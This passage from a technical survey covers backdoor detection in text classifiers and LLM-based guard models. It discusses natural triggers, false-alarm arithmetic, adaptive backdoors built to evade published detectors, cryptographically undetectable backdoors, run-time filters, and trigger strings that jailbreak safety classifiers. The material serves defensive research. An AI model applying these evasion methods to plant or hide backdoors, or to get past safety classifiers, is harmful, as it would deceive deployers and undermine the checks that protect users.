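NIST also selected its models for accuracy. For the March and April 2021 rounds, it left 17,570 models unused, some because they were surplus and others because they were not accurate enough. Excluding the inaccurate models made detectors less likely to mistake ordinary classification errors for a backdoor. Public repositories have no such filter, so a deployer may have to judge a model that NIST would have rejected.

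## False alarms and what a score means for one model

A detector can flag a clean model because adding a particular word changes the model's answers. Suppose a clean film-review classifier gives a short, favourable review a logit difference of 2 in favour of positive, or a probability of 88%. Adding "unwatchable" lowers the difference by 5, to -3, and the probability of positive falls to 5%. If the word does this to most favourable reviews, trigger inversion will find it, even though nobody planted it.

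### Natural triggers in public models

Shen, Liu and colleagues, in *Hardening Modern Pre-trained NLP Models Against Backdoors*, give three examples from public sentiment classifiers.

| Classifier | Text added at the start | Change of label |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (DistilBERT) | "torpedoes cyber filmmaking" | Positive to negative |
| Short film reviews (BERT) | "refreshing" | Negative to positive |
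| Yelp reviews (ALBERT) | "giving four because" | Negative to positive |

"Refreshing" is praise, and "giving four because" sounds like the start of a four-star review, so these two models seem to rely too much on sensible associations. "Torpedoes cyber filmmaking" is harder to explain, and someone could easily mistake it for a planted trigger.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, developed the gradient-guided word search that later papers call UAT. It looks for a short string that pushes a clean model towards a chosen answer regardless of the rest of the text. For classifiers, a single word could be enough. In the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where it does, so a natural trigger can be about as reliable as a planted one. The strings also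 worked on models other than the one used to find them.

Odd wording doesn't show whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) cites "zoning tapping fiennes" as a natural trigger that simple checks would catch, and describes a search for natural triggers that read like normal English. Planted triggers also range from "cf" to fluent sentences.

If a trigger is natural, the publisher did not plant it, but the model still has a weakness that anyone can exploit by downloading the same public checkpoint, running the same search and putting the word in an abusive comment. Reese and colleagues make the same point about natural triggers in general, and say that these triggers make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear.

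### Clean models that many teams misjudged

The Johns Hopkins team in TrojAI took the best detector from each competing team and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged.

| Text round | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 252 | 36 (14%) |
| April 2021 | 240 | 16 (7%) |
| May 2021 | 192 | 8 (4%) |
| September 2021 | 180 | 7 (4%) |
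| January 2022 | 216 | 22 (10%) |

The March figure is doubtful because that round had wrong labels. For the other rounds, the table suggests that false alarms often come from something in the model rather than from the quirks of one detector.

The researchers then looked for features that the misjudged models shared. In March, half of them were trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round, and in April and January they again tended to share a dataset. Models might learn bad shortcuts from such a dataset, or the detectors might just work poorly on models trained on it. The misjudged models also tended to have had stronger adversarial training. Neither pattern held in every round, and the researchers did not check whether the text models contained natural triggers.

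The team searched for natural triggers in image classifiers by optimising small patches on traffic signs. These patches worked less reliably than planted triggers, which succeeded almost every time. The team concluded that natural triggers had not distorted TrojAI's scores. I would not extend that conclusion to text, given how well Wallace and colleagues' words worked on clean models.

### Comparing a trigger with ordinary class differences

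Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, start from the idea that a natural trigger works by imitating the target class. "Refreshing" makes a bad review look like a good one, whereas "cf" has nothing to do with good reviews. Their method, Ex-Ray, takes a trigger that another detector has found and tests it in three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons in one layer that separates the two classes. Swapping the values of these neurons between an example of each class must swap both labels.
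2. Find the smallest set that separates the original examples from the same examples with the trigger added.
3. Treat the trigger as natural if the two sets overlap enough.

Each neuron gets a value between 0 and 1 for how much of it has to be swapped. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the resulting lists, the overlap is

Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) / min(Σ*M*₁, Σ*M*₂).

Suppose that the second and fourth neurons in a layer of five separate toxic from acceptable comments, so *M*₁ is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). A trigger with *M*₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0.8, 0) has an overlap of 1.8/1.8 = 1 and looks natural. A trigger with *M*₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) has an overlap of 0 and looks planted.

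Ex-Ray reduced false alarms in TrojAI's image rounds. In the August 2020 round, the detector ABS alone caught 254 of the 276 models with a polygon trigger and wrongly flagged 218 of the 552 clean models. With Ex-Ray added, it caught 198 of the models with the trigger and wrongly flagged 19 clean ones. Across the datasets, Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections.

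The lost detections could be a bigger problem for text. An attacker might choose an ordinary positive word as a trigger, and that word would activate some of the same neurons that mark positive reviews. Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray only on images. Two text detectors that several of the same researchers built later, PICCOLO and DBS, rely on a simpler comparison with a known clean model.

### Discounting a class's own features

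Many detectors compute a suspicion score for every class and flag the model if one class stands out, but a clean class can stand out because it is easy to recognise. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, correct for this within the detector's search. Both the class's ordinary features and the trigger contribute to the score of a backdoor's target class, while only ordinary features contribute to a clean class's score.

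The researchers explain the method with a linear classifier. Suppose the detector's score is the highest logit that any input vector of length 1 can produce. Class A is clean, and its weight vector has length 5 in the direction of its ordinary features. Class B is the target, with a component of 3 for its ordinary features and, at right angles to that, 2 for the trigger. Their scores are

A: 5, B: √(3² + 2²) = 3.6,

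so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search may use only inputs at right angles to each class's ordinary features, A's score falls to 0 and B's to 2.

In a real network, the method estimates each class's ordinary features from a small clean sample and penalises the search for moving towards them. It can be added to many existing detectors, and in principle DBS could use the same penalty. But the researchers tested it on three image datasets, not on text. A two-label filter would also give it little to compare, because one of two classes can hardly be an outlier.

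### Training models to have fewer natural triggers

TrojAI's organisers instead changed the models. After natural triggers caused many false alarms in the August 2020 image round, they introduced adversarial training in the next round to suppress them. Liu and colleagues found a lower false positive rate in that round. This seems to conflict with the Johns Hopkins team's later finding that misjudged clean models tended to have had more adversarial training, but neither comparison was a controlled experiment.

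Shen and colleagues ran a direct test for text. They used DBS to find the best string of each length up to 64 tokens (32 for short reviews), then averaged the success rates over all lengths and both directions. The table gives this average for models without planted backdoors.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 72% | 57% | 8% |
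| Short film reviews | 93% | 92% | 34% |
| Yelp reviews | 91% | 75% | 34% |

The figures for short reviews are less alarming than they look because a 32-token string is longer than the average review, which has 21 words. Adversarial training was of limited help, probably because it alters each text differently, while a trigger is a single string that works on many texts.

The last column is for Shen and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly searches for a trigger, adds it to clean texts with their correct labels and trains the model on them. How well this works depends on the trigger's length. In one film-review model, training against only 64-token strings reduced the triggers' average success rate from 89% to 62%, and choosing lengths at random reduced it to 56%. The final method searches for the shortest string that still works at least 80% of the time and trains the model against it,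 which reduced the average to 12%.

Hardening also removed false alarms in a test on 40 sentiment models from the January 2022 round. Before it, PICCOLO flagged four clean models and DBS three. Afterwards neither flagged any, and both caught as many backdoored models as before. (The paper describes 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, but its reported rates fit 24 and 16.)

However, the researchers hardened only the models they knew to be clean. A deployer doesn't know whether a download is clean, and hardening it before the scan could erase a planted trigger along with the natural ones. Hardening only the reference models could cause more false alarms, because an ordinary clean download would then have more natural triggers than the clean models used to set the cut-off. The method would suit publishers, who could harden their models before release.

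### What an alarm is worth

When backdoors are rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false. At a cut-off of 0.5, the eight selected detectors from the April 2021 round correctly classified 91.98% of models without a trigger and 84.76% of models with one. A score of exactly 0.5 counted as wrong.

Imagine 10,000 downloaded classifiers, of which 100 have a backdoor. At these rates, the detector catches 85 of the 100 and also flags 794 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 85 of the 879 alarms are correct, or about 10%. The general formula is

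P(backdoor | alarm) = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*),

where *r* is the share of models with a backdoor, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate.

| Models with a backdoor | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of a backdoor after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.017% |

The top row matches the rate of backdoored models in the TrojAI contest, but nobody knows the rate in public repositories. There is no confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in a public text classifier's weights, so even 1 in 1,000 may be far too high for an average download. A deployer with reason to think someone is targeting them should assume a higher rate than average.

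A clean verdict cuts the odds of a backdoor by a factor of about six. When backdoors are rare, the odds after a clean verdict are low mostly because they were low before the test. The verdict applies only to static triggers like those in the April round. If the detector can't find style triggers at all, a clean verdict doesn't change the chance of a style backdoor.

A detector's score needs the same correction. Suppose its probabilities are accurate for a collection in which half the models have a backdoor. To adapt a score *s* to a different share *r*, multiply the odds:

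new odds = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *r*/(1 − *r*).

If 1 in 100 models has a backdoor, a score of 0.9 becomes odds of 9 × 1/99 = 0.09, or a probability of about 8%. A score of 0.99 becomes 50%. TrojAI's contestants often clipped extreme scores, so a backdoor may be unlikely even when such a detector gives its highest score.

Reducing false alarms can therefore be worth missing some backdoors. With Ex-Ray, ABS caught 72% of the polygon backdoors instead of 92%, but its false positive rate fell from 39% to 3.4%. If 1 in 100 models had such a backdoor, the chance that a flagged model actually has one would rise from 2% to 17%.

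If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, a detector that catches 85% of backdoors needs a false positive rate of about 0.085% for half its alarms to be right. Confirming a rate that low takes more clean models than any of the text rounds had. A detector with no false alarms on the 240 clean models from April could still have a false positive rate of 1.2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.085% would take about 3,500 clean models without a false alarm. The rate also has to apply to the deployer's task. The 8% figure comes from product-review classifiers, and toxicity filters may well have more natural triggers, as GRABBD's false alarms suggest.

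### A million messages a day

The same arithmetic applies to filters that check each input. On a platform with a million messages a day, a filter with a 5% false positive rate flags about 50,000 clean messages daily. If an attacker sends 100 messages with a trigger that day and the filter catches 91, matching DAN's average detection rate on tweets, about one flagged message in 550 contains a trigger. Reading a day's flagged messages at ten seconds each would take 139 hours, or about 17 working days.

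To get down to 1,000 false alarms a day, the platform would need a rate of 0.1%. Setting a threshold that strict takes thousands of clean texts, and the filter would also miss more triggers.

Using the filter as a first stage takes fewer resources. Reese and colleagues suggest pairing a fast, less accurate filter with a slower, more accurate method, and using the rejected inputs to correct the model offline. A platform could, for instance, send flagged messages to a classifier from another publisher and ask a person to read only those on which the two classifiers disagree. It could also look for words that are unusually common among the flagged messages, because messages that use a static trigger all contain the same string, while ordinary false alarms have many different causes.

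### What to do after an alarm

If trigger inversion flagged the model, the deployer should test the string it found on texts that the search didn't use, because a search over thousands of words can find one that happens to work on a handful of examples. A word that flips half of all comments has a 1 in 32 chance of flipping all of five, but only about a one in a million chance of flipping all of 20. In TrojAI's February 2021 image round, the organisers supplied two to five clean images instead of 10 to 20, and Liu and colleagues found that false alarms became more common. If a string flips all of 100 new comments, its true success rate is very probably above 97%.

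How suspicious a string is also depends on its meaning and which label it causes. A neutral word that gets abuse labelled acceptable is much more suspicious than an insult that gets a harmless comment labelled toxic. Testing the string on an unrelated classifier for the same task can also help. If the string works there too, it is probably natural, because two publishers are unlikely to have planted the same trigger. Failure is weaker evidence that the trigger was planted, since some natural triggers don't transfer.

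An alarm from a meta-classifier should be checked with a second kind of test, preferably one that makes different mistakes. Suppose both tests have the April error rates and 1 in 100 models has a backdoor. If their mistakes were independent, a model that both flagged would have a 53% chance of having a backdoor. But if the second test also flagged half of the clean models that the first had wrongly flagged, and confirmed 90% of the first test's correct detections, the chance would be only 16%. Judging by the Johns Hopkins team's table, the lower figure is more realistic, at least for detectors of the kinds that competed in TrojAI.

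Rejecting the model is often sensible even when the alarm is probably false. If a deployed backdoor would cost 20 times as much as switching to another model, switching is worthwhile whenever the chance of a backdoor exceeds 5%. A 5% chance is nowhere near enough to accuse the publisher, though. A natural trigger is a weaker reason to switch, because another model trained on similar data may have the same trigger.

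When no good substitute exists, the deployer can retrain the model. Shen and colleagues applied their hardening method to 30 models with three kinds of planted backdoor, including ones based on sentence structure and word substitution. Average attack success rates fell from 92–98% to 4–10%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on clean texts left them at 15% or more. In models trained on long film reviews, the average success rate of natural triggers rose from 72% to 77% after fine-tuning. Hardening those models used 5% of the training data, or 1,250 labelled reviews, which is more than many deployers have.

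TrojAI scored such repairs with a measure called fidelity:

(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

If retraining cuts the ASR from 98% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 90%, fidelity is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93. The organisers could calculate fidelity because they had planted the triggers. A deployer can measure the ASR only for a trigger they have recovered, so a second trigger in the same model could survive without affecting the score. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that after a repair, "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

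## Backdoors built to escape detection

Nearly all the backdoors described so far came from attackers who did not try to defeat the detector under test. A real attacker can download the published detectors and run them on a model before releasing it. An adaptive backdoor is built with knowledge of the detector and meant to escape it.

An attacker can get past a public detector by training several backdoored models and publishing one that passes. If the detector catches 85% of backdoored models and the results are independent, an attacker who trains ten has an 80% chance that at least one passes. The 85% detection rate is therefore of little use to someone who downloads the published model.

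The deployer has one advantage because the attacker has to finalize the weights before publishing them, and the deployer can scan them later with a detector that didn't exist at the time.

### How often researchers test for this

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defence papers and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). They write in the introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, but their own count doesn't support that.

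Even 58% is probably generous, because it counts papers that considered an adaptive attacker whether or not the defence held up. The people who design a defence usually also design the attack on it, and they have little reason to search hard for one that works. Many of the other attacks in these papers are old, and the newest of the five most often used dates from 2021.

The surveyed papers mostly study images, and Abad and colleagues give no separate figure for text. Their own experiments, all on images, suggest that an attack can evade a detector it was not designed to evade. Three detectors found two of the attacks across several architectures but missed Narcissus, an existing attack that leaves the training labels correct.

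### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest between attackers and defenders held at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2022. The contest used only image classifiers.

In one track, teams had to build backdoors that were hard to detect. Each team submitted 200 small networks that recognised handwritten digits, with triggers and target labels chosen by the organisers. Every backdoor needed an attack success rate above 97%. The organisers then ran three detectors, including the meta-classifier MNTD. Each team's score was the highest ROC-AUC that any of the three achieved, and the lowest score won.

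| Source of the backdoored networks | Highest ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard attack | 0.94 |
| Organisers' own evasive method | 0.74 |
| Third-placed team | 0.54 |
| Second-placed team | 0.53 |
| First-placed team | 0.49 |

The scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing a detector below 0.5, where reversing its scores would make it useful again. Mazeika and colleagues say the leading teams still beat the organisers' method after allowing for this. MNTD fell to chance even though the organisers had trained it on examples of the submitted networks.

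For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them backdoored with the NJUST team's method. (The organisers describe it as the winning method, but NJUST is second in their table.) Entrants then tried to detect these backdoors. The next table compares their results with those from the main detection track, which used the organisers' own hard-to-detect backdoors in networks for four image datasets. Neural Cleanse and ABS are established trigger-inversion methods for images.

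| Detector | Main detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MNTD | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ABS | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Best new detector | 1.00 | 1.00 |

New detectors easily found backdoors that two established detectors could identify no better than chance. Two teams perfectly separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones in the final round, and a third team scored 0.997. One of the perfect detectors was a neural network that took the weights directly as input. Mazeika and colleagues consider this good news for defenders because it suggests that a backdoor is hard to plant without leaving a trace in the weights.

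A deployer can't count on the same success, because the contest gave entrants in the detection task labelled example networks to learn from, while someone who downloads one suspicious checkpoint has no examples of that attacker's work. Recovering the trigger was also much harder than detecting the backdoor. In a separate track, the best team's guesses at the trigger's position and shape had an average overlap score of only 28%, where 100% is an exact match.

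The organisers left text models out because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect backdoors for them. They expected image results to remain relevant, since some detection methods had transferred from images to text. But Reese and colleagues report from TrojAI that a technique that works for images often fails for language, and that moving to a new domain took the teams considerable work.

In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker can defeat gradient-based trigger inversion on image classifiers without weakening the backdoor or making it easier to find by weight analysis. Their universities all took part in TrojAI, and by their count trigger inversion had won nine of its 11 rounds up to then.

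### What the record supports for text

There is little evidence on how well detectors find backdoors built to evade them in text classifiers. TrojAI's text rounds had no adaptive attacker, so most of the evidence comes from researchers attacking their own detection methods, as Zeng and colleagues did with CLIBE.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) extends to language models the idea of discounting a class's ordinary features during trigger inversion. It tests the resulting detector against two adaptive triggers, each planted in ten film-review classifiers built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The attacks succeeded almost every time, and average clean accuracy stayed above 90%.

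| Version of the detector | Milder trigger | Stronger trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous search | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Search over real tokens | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten models are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. A detector that misses all ten could still have a true rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. But a fall from ten detections to none is far too large to be due to chance.

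The stronger trigger had a disadvantage for the attacker, because the backdoor also began to respond to other words. ONION, the perplexity filter, removed both trigger words from the inputs, while clean accuracy dropped by 4%. A simple run-time filter thus worked against a backdoor that the model scan had missed, though a more fluent trigger might have escaped both.

Liu and Zou explicitly call their main comparison non-adaptive, which makes clear that they assumed an attacker who ignores the detector in their tests on toxicity classifiers. They report a separate stress test on news classifiers.

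There appears to be no text equivalent of the 2022 challenge, in which one group tried to hide backdoors in classifiers and another developed new detectors to find them. So it is unclear whether text detectors would fail as badly as the established image detectors did, or whether new ones would make up the loss as quickly. Reese and colleagues caution that trigger inversion assumes the trigger is consistent and has a small footprint in the model's internal features, which may not be true of an adaptive trigger.

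### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better detectors won't find the backdoor in every model. In their definition, the attacker's training procedure produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change an input slightly and reverse the classifier's answer.

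The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the attacker's classifier from an honestly trained one. For every such test, the difference

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)|

must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on. The detection rate and the false positive rate of any practical test would then be almost equal, and its ROC-AUC would be about 0.5.

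There are two main results, which differ in what the tester may see.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester sees | Outputs on inputs of their choice | All the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for a second type of network, a statistical problem called sparse PCA |
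| Can an outsider reuse a trigger? | No | Yes, after seeing one |

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on such functions, though nobody has proved that they exist. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions, and they are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

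In the black-box result, the trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Looking at the weights doesn't help anyone find an input that sets off this backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail even for a deployer with the full checkpoint. That deployer might still notice the part of the network that recognises the signature by comparing the model with the published architecture, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it. They think an attacker might be able to hide it in some cases.

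The white-box result is stronger because nothing in the weights gives the backdoor away, but it covers far fewer models. In the main version, the classifier computes

label = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

The values *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are drawn at random, and training adjusts only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and interferes only with the random numbers. A customer who demanded proof that the training had followed the agreed procedure would still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the source of the randomness.

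The white-box theorem doesn't cover a transformer fine-tuned for text, because training normally changes the weights in all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The black-box theorem covers a fine-tuned transformer in principle, but it assumes the customer can only send queries. Both proofs treat an input as a list of numbers that the attacker can alter slightly, and don't address whether a comment altered in a comparable way would still read naturally.

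The paper's summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" therefore overstates what is known about BERT checkpoints. No theorem proves that a reliable test for them is possible or impossible. The results do rule out a test that works on every possible model, if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

Further training is not a sure way to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one that is similar in size, behaves identically, and does not change under gradient training. However, a deployer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it had not changed.

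### Backdoors planted through poisoned labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that favours defenders when information about the trigger enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. In that case, the model must learn which texts count as triggered from some number of examples, *m*. A defender with *m* labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training procedure, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

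Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using 10,000 triggered examples. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's copy distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Rule that activates the backdoor | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Secret rule that is easy to learn | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
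| Secret rule that is hard to learn | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The results for structure and style are encouraging, but the defender needs examples of triggered texts, which a deployer checking a new download doesn't have. A forum might collect some after an attack, but probably not thousands. With 1,000 triggered examples, the defender's accuracy on the easy secret rule was only 0.67 to 0.79.

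Kaneko also points out that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor. An attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint doesn't need poisoned labels. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights so that outsiders can't find an input that activates the backdoor. This brings the theory closer to text models, but the claim that the trigger can't be found is weaker than a claim that the model looks clean.

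### Altering inputs at run time

If inspection can't find a backdoor, the deployer may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's outputs. The average changes only gradually as the input changes, so a small trigger can't move it far. For outputs between −1 and 1, they prove that

change in output ≤ 3.84 × size of the trigger / σ,

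where σ is the amount of noise. If σ is 10 and the trigger moves the input by a distance of 0.5, the output changes by at most 0.19. This holds however the attacker built the model.

The limit on lost accuracy has stricter conditions. It assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region and that the correct answer changes slowly from one input to the next. The average error then rises by at most

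2 × *L* × σ × √*d*,

where *d* is the number of dimensions and *L* is the fastest rate at which the correct answer can change. With 768 dimensions and σ at 10, keeping this limit below 0.1 requires an *L* of about 0.00018. The correct answer could then change by no more than 0.0001 over the distance that the trigger covers.

Language doesn't behave like that, because adding "not" to a comment can reverse its meaning. A deployer can measure the loss of accuracy on the clean sample instead of using the formula, but the protection still covers only triggers that are small compared with the noise. A trigger sentence changes much more of a short comment than a single word does, and a change of style may affect every word. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the method doesn't give absolute immunity, particularly if the attacker knows how much noise to expect.

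*Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents a run-time backdoor detector for models that generate text. It checks how an input affects the model's response to a harmful test request, called a probe. In an adaptive test where the attacker knew the exact probe, the detector's ROC-AUC fell to 0.42. Its developers consider this scenario unrealistic because a defender can choose from an unlimited supply of probes and keep the choice private. That is reasonable as long as the defender doesn't use the published probe.

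*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a better result for a detector that measures how well the model's predictions agree with those of a second model. Its developers tested the detector against attackers who knew exactly how this signal worked. In one test, the detector still had a ROC-AUC of 0.92 against a fully effective backdoor. Attacks that suppressed the signal more strongly succeeded much less often. The developers chose the attacks, so a more determined attacker might find a better balance between evasion and success.

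Run-time detection has theoretical limits too. Kaneko describes a 2025 result by Christiano and colleagues about a game in which the attacker chooses a backdoored function and the defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender can win efficiently if an algorithm can efficiently learn that class of functions from examples. No efficient defence works in every case for a much broader class of functions, under a stronger cryptographic assumption.

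A forum can make it harder for an attacker to prepare by choosing its filter after downloading the model and keeping the details private. With RAP, for example, the forum could pick its own rare word and threshold. The attacker can still post comments and see which ones get through, so a filter that works at first may need new settings later.

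## Classifiers built on large language models

A guard model is a language model that labels a user's prompt or another model's reply as safe or unsafe. It does the same job as the forum's toxicity filter, but it is far larger than a BERT classifier and produces its label differently. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers backdoored safety classifiers built on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT base.

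### How a guard model produces a label

A BERT classifier ends in a component with one output per class. A guard model lacks this component and writes its label as text, so the label is the next token to which the model gives the highest probability. Suppose it gives "safe" a probability of 2%, "unsafe" 90% and all other tokens 8%. The deployer can ignore the other tokens and rescale the probabilities of the two labels to 2.2% and 97.8%. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

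A typical input contains a policy describing what counts as unsafe, then the message, then an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and Zou see these classifiers as mainly useful where definitions change too quickly to retrain a conventional classifier. But a new policy changes every input, so the results of a backdoor scan under one policy may not hold under another.

### Which tests carry over

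The table is based on a guard model with the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers. Such a model needs about 73 times as much computation per token as BERT base.

| Test | What still holds | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | It needs only the message | Nothing, and fluent triggers still pass |
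| STRIP and RAP | The model still gives each label a probability | The edits must leave the policy intact, and each run costs much more |
| DAN | The deployer can read the internal vectors | The covariance matrix needs at least 4,096 clean texts instead of 768 |
| Trigger inversion | There are only a few labels to try | The vocabulary is four times as large, and gradients cost more |
| Meta-classifier | Weights and outputs are available | Each reference model costs about 73 times as much to train |

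The earlier estimate for training 100 BERT reference models on 25,000 comments was six hours and $12. The same calculation for the larger model gives about 18 days and $850, and the 100 models would take up 1.6 terabytes. Weight analysis may also work less well on the larger model. Reese and colleagues found it most effective on small models, because a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant in large ones.

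Even testing each token individually becomes slow. If a graphics card runs BERT on 10,000 comments a second, it would run the larger model on about 140. Inserting each of the larger model's 128,000 tokens into 20 abusive comments would take about five hours, compared with about a minute for BERT and its vocabulary of roughly 30,000 tokens.

A guard model has only a few labels, so the deployer can search for a trigger for each one, whereas an attacker can make a text generator produce any sentence. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, which is too pessimistic for guard models in this respect.

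### Discounting words that naturally signal a class

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, adapted trigger inversion to a language model used as a classifier. Their method, BABI, searches for real tokens and uses clean texts to discount words such as "magnificent", which ought to make a review look positive. For a candidate string *z* and a possible target label *t*, it computes

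score = *M* + λ*K*,

where a low score is suspicious. *M* is the average probability of the correct label minus that of *t*, when *z* is added to clean texts from other classes. *K* is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal vector for *z* alone and its vectors for clean texts that really belong to *t*. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

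Suppose "magnificent" has an *M* of −0.95 and a *K* of 0.62, while the planted word "seriously" has −0.85 and 0.60. "Magnificent" changes the labels more effectively. But with λ at 40, the value Li and colleagues used, "magnificent" scores 23.85 and "seriously" scores 23.15, and the lower score ranks higher. The penalty at this setting is so strong that a difference of 0.05 in similarity outweighs the largest possible difference in *M*.

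The search has four steps:

1. Remove tokens that the original model, before fine-tuning, already associates strongly with the label.
2. Score every remaining token and keep the best 20.
3. Add each token in the vocabulary to each of the 20, try every order, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat up to a length of three tokens, then compare how strongly the best five strings for each label change the model's answers.

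Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of FLAN-T5-small to classify film reviews, and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in five of them. They mislabelled the poisoned reviews in three of these and left the labels correct in the other two. The attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. The search used 50 clean reviews per class from a different dataset.

In all five backdoored models, "seriously" ranked between second and fifth among single tokens. The string "Tell me seriously" came first in one model and second in another. On a plot of the two detection measures, the target labels of the five backdoored models were separate from the 15 other labels (both labels of each clean model and the non-target label of each backdoored one).

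This result is promising but rests on very little evidence. All five backdoors used the same trigger, and the researchers drew the region that separates the cases on a plot of the same ten models. FLAN-T5-small also has fewer parameters than BERT base, so the experiment covers how a language model produces labels but not the size of a large one. The third step of the search could take too long on a large model. With 50 texts, 128,000 tokens and all six orders of three tokens, extending 20 pairs takes 768 million model runs, or about two months at 140 runs a second.

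Some natural associations also got past the first step. One high-ranking token was "sănătos", Romanian for "healthy". Another was "eficiency", which looks like a misspelt positive word but is a fragment the tokenizer produces when it splits "deficiency". Neither appeared in the best two-token strings.

### Telling planted triggers from unplanted ones

A string that reliably changes a language model's answer is not necessarily the planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that tested whether entrants could find the planted triggers. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target sentences. Entrants received all the target sentences and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

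Entrants received two scores between 0 and 1. The first measured how closely the model's output matched the target sentence when the model was given the entrant's string. The second, called recall, measured how closely the entrant's strings matched the real triggers, based on shared words and phrases. The winning team scored 0.987 on the first but only 0.167 on recall, which is within the range of 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences written in the style of the known triggers would have scored.

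The winners could therefore make the model produce almost any target sentence without learning which triggers the organisers had planted. Maloyan and colleagues tried several objective functions, but none distinguished the real triggers from other strings. In the models from the contest's development phase, a search that started at a real trigger could easily find a string that worked better.

A deployer who scans a guard model can guess that the target label is probably "safe", which gives them one of the contest entrants' advantages, but they have no known triggers to learn from. They may not need to do everything the contest required, since they only have to decide whether to use the model. But if every guard model has strings that make it label abuse as safe, finding such a string is not evidence of a backdoor.

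In *ToxScreen*, planted triggers made safety classifiers built on Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B label 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts as safe. But a sweep through the vocabulary also returned many unplanted strings that worked as general-purpose jailbreaks. On a classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the real trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. On one built on OLMo-3-7B, unplanted strings worked better than the trigger, which ranked 23rd.

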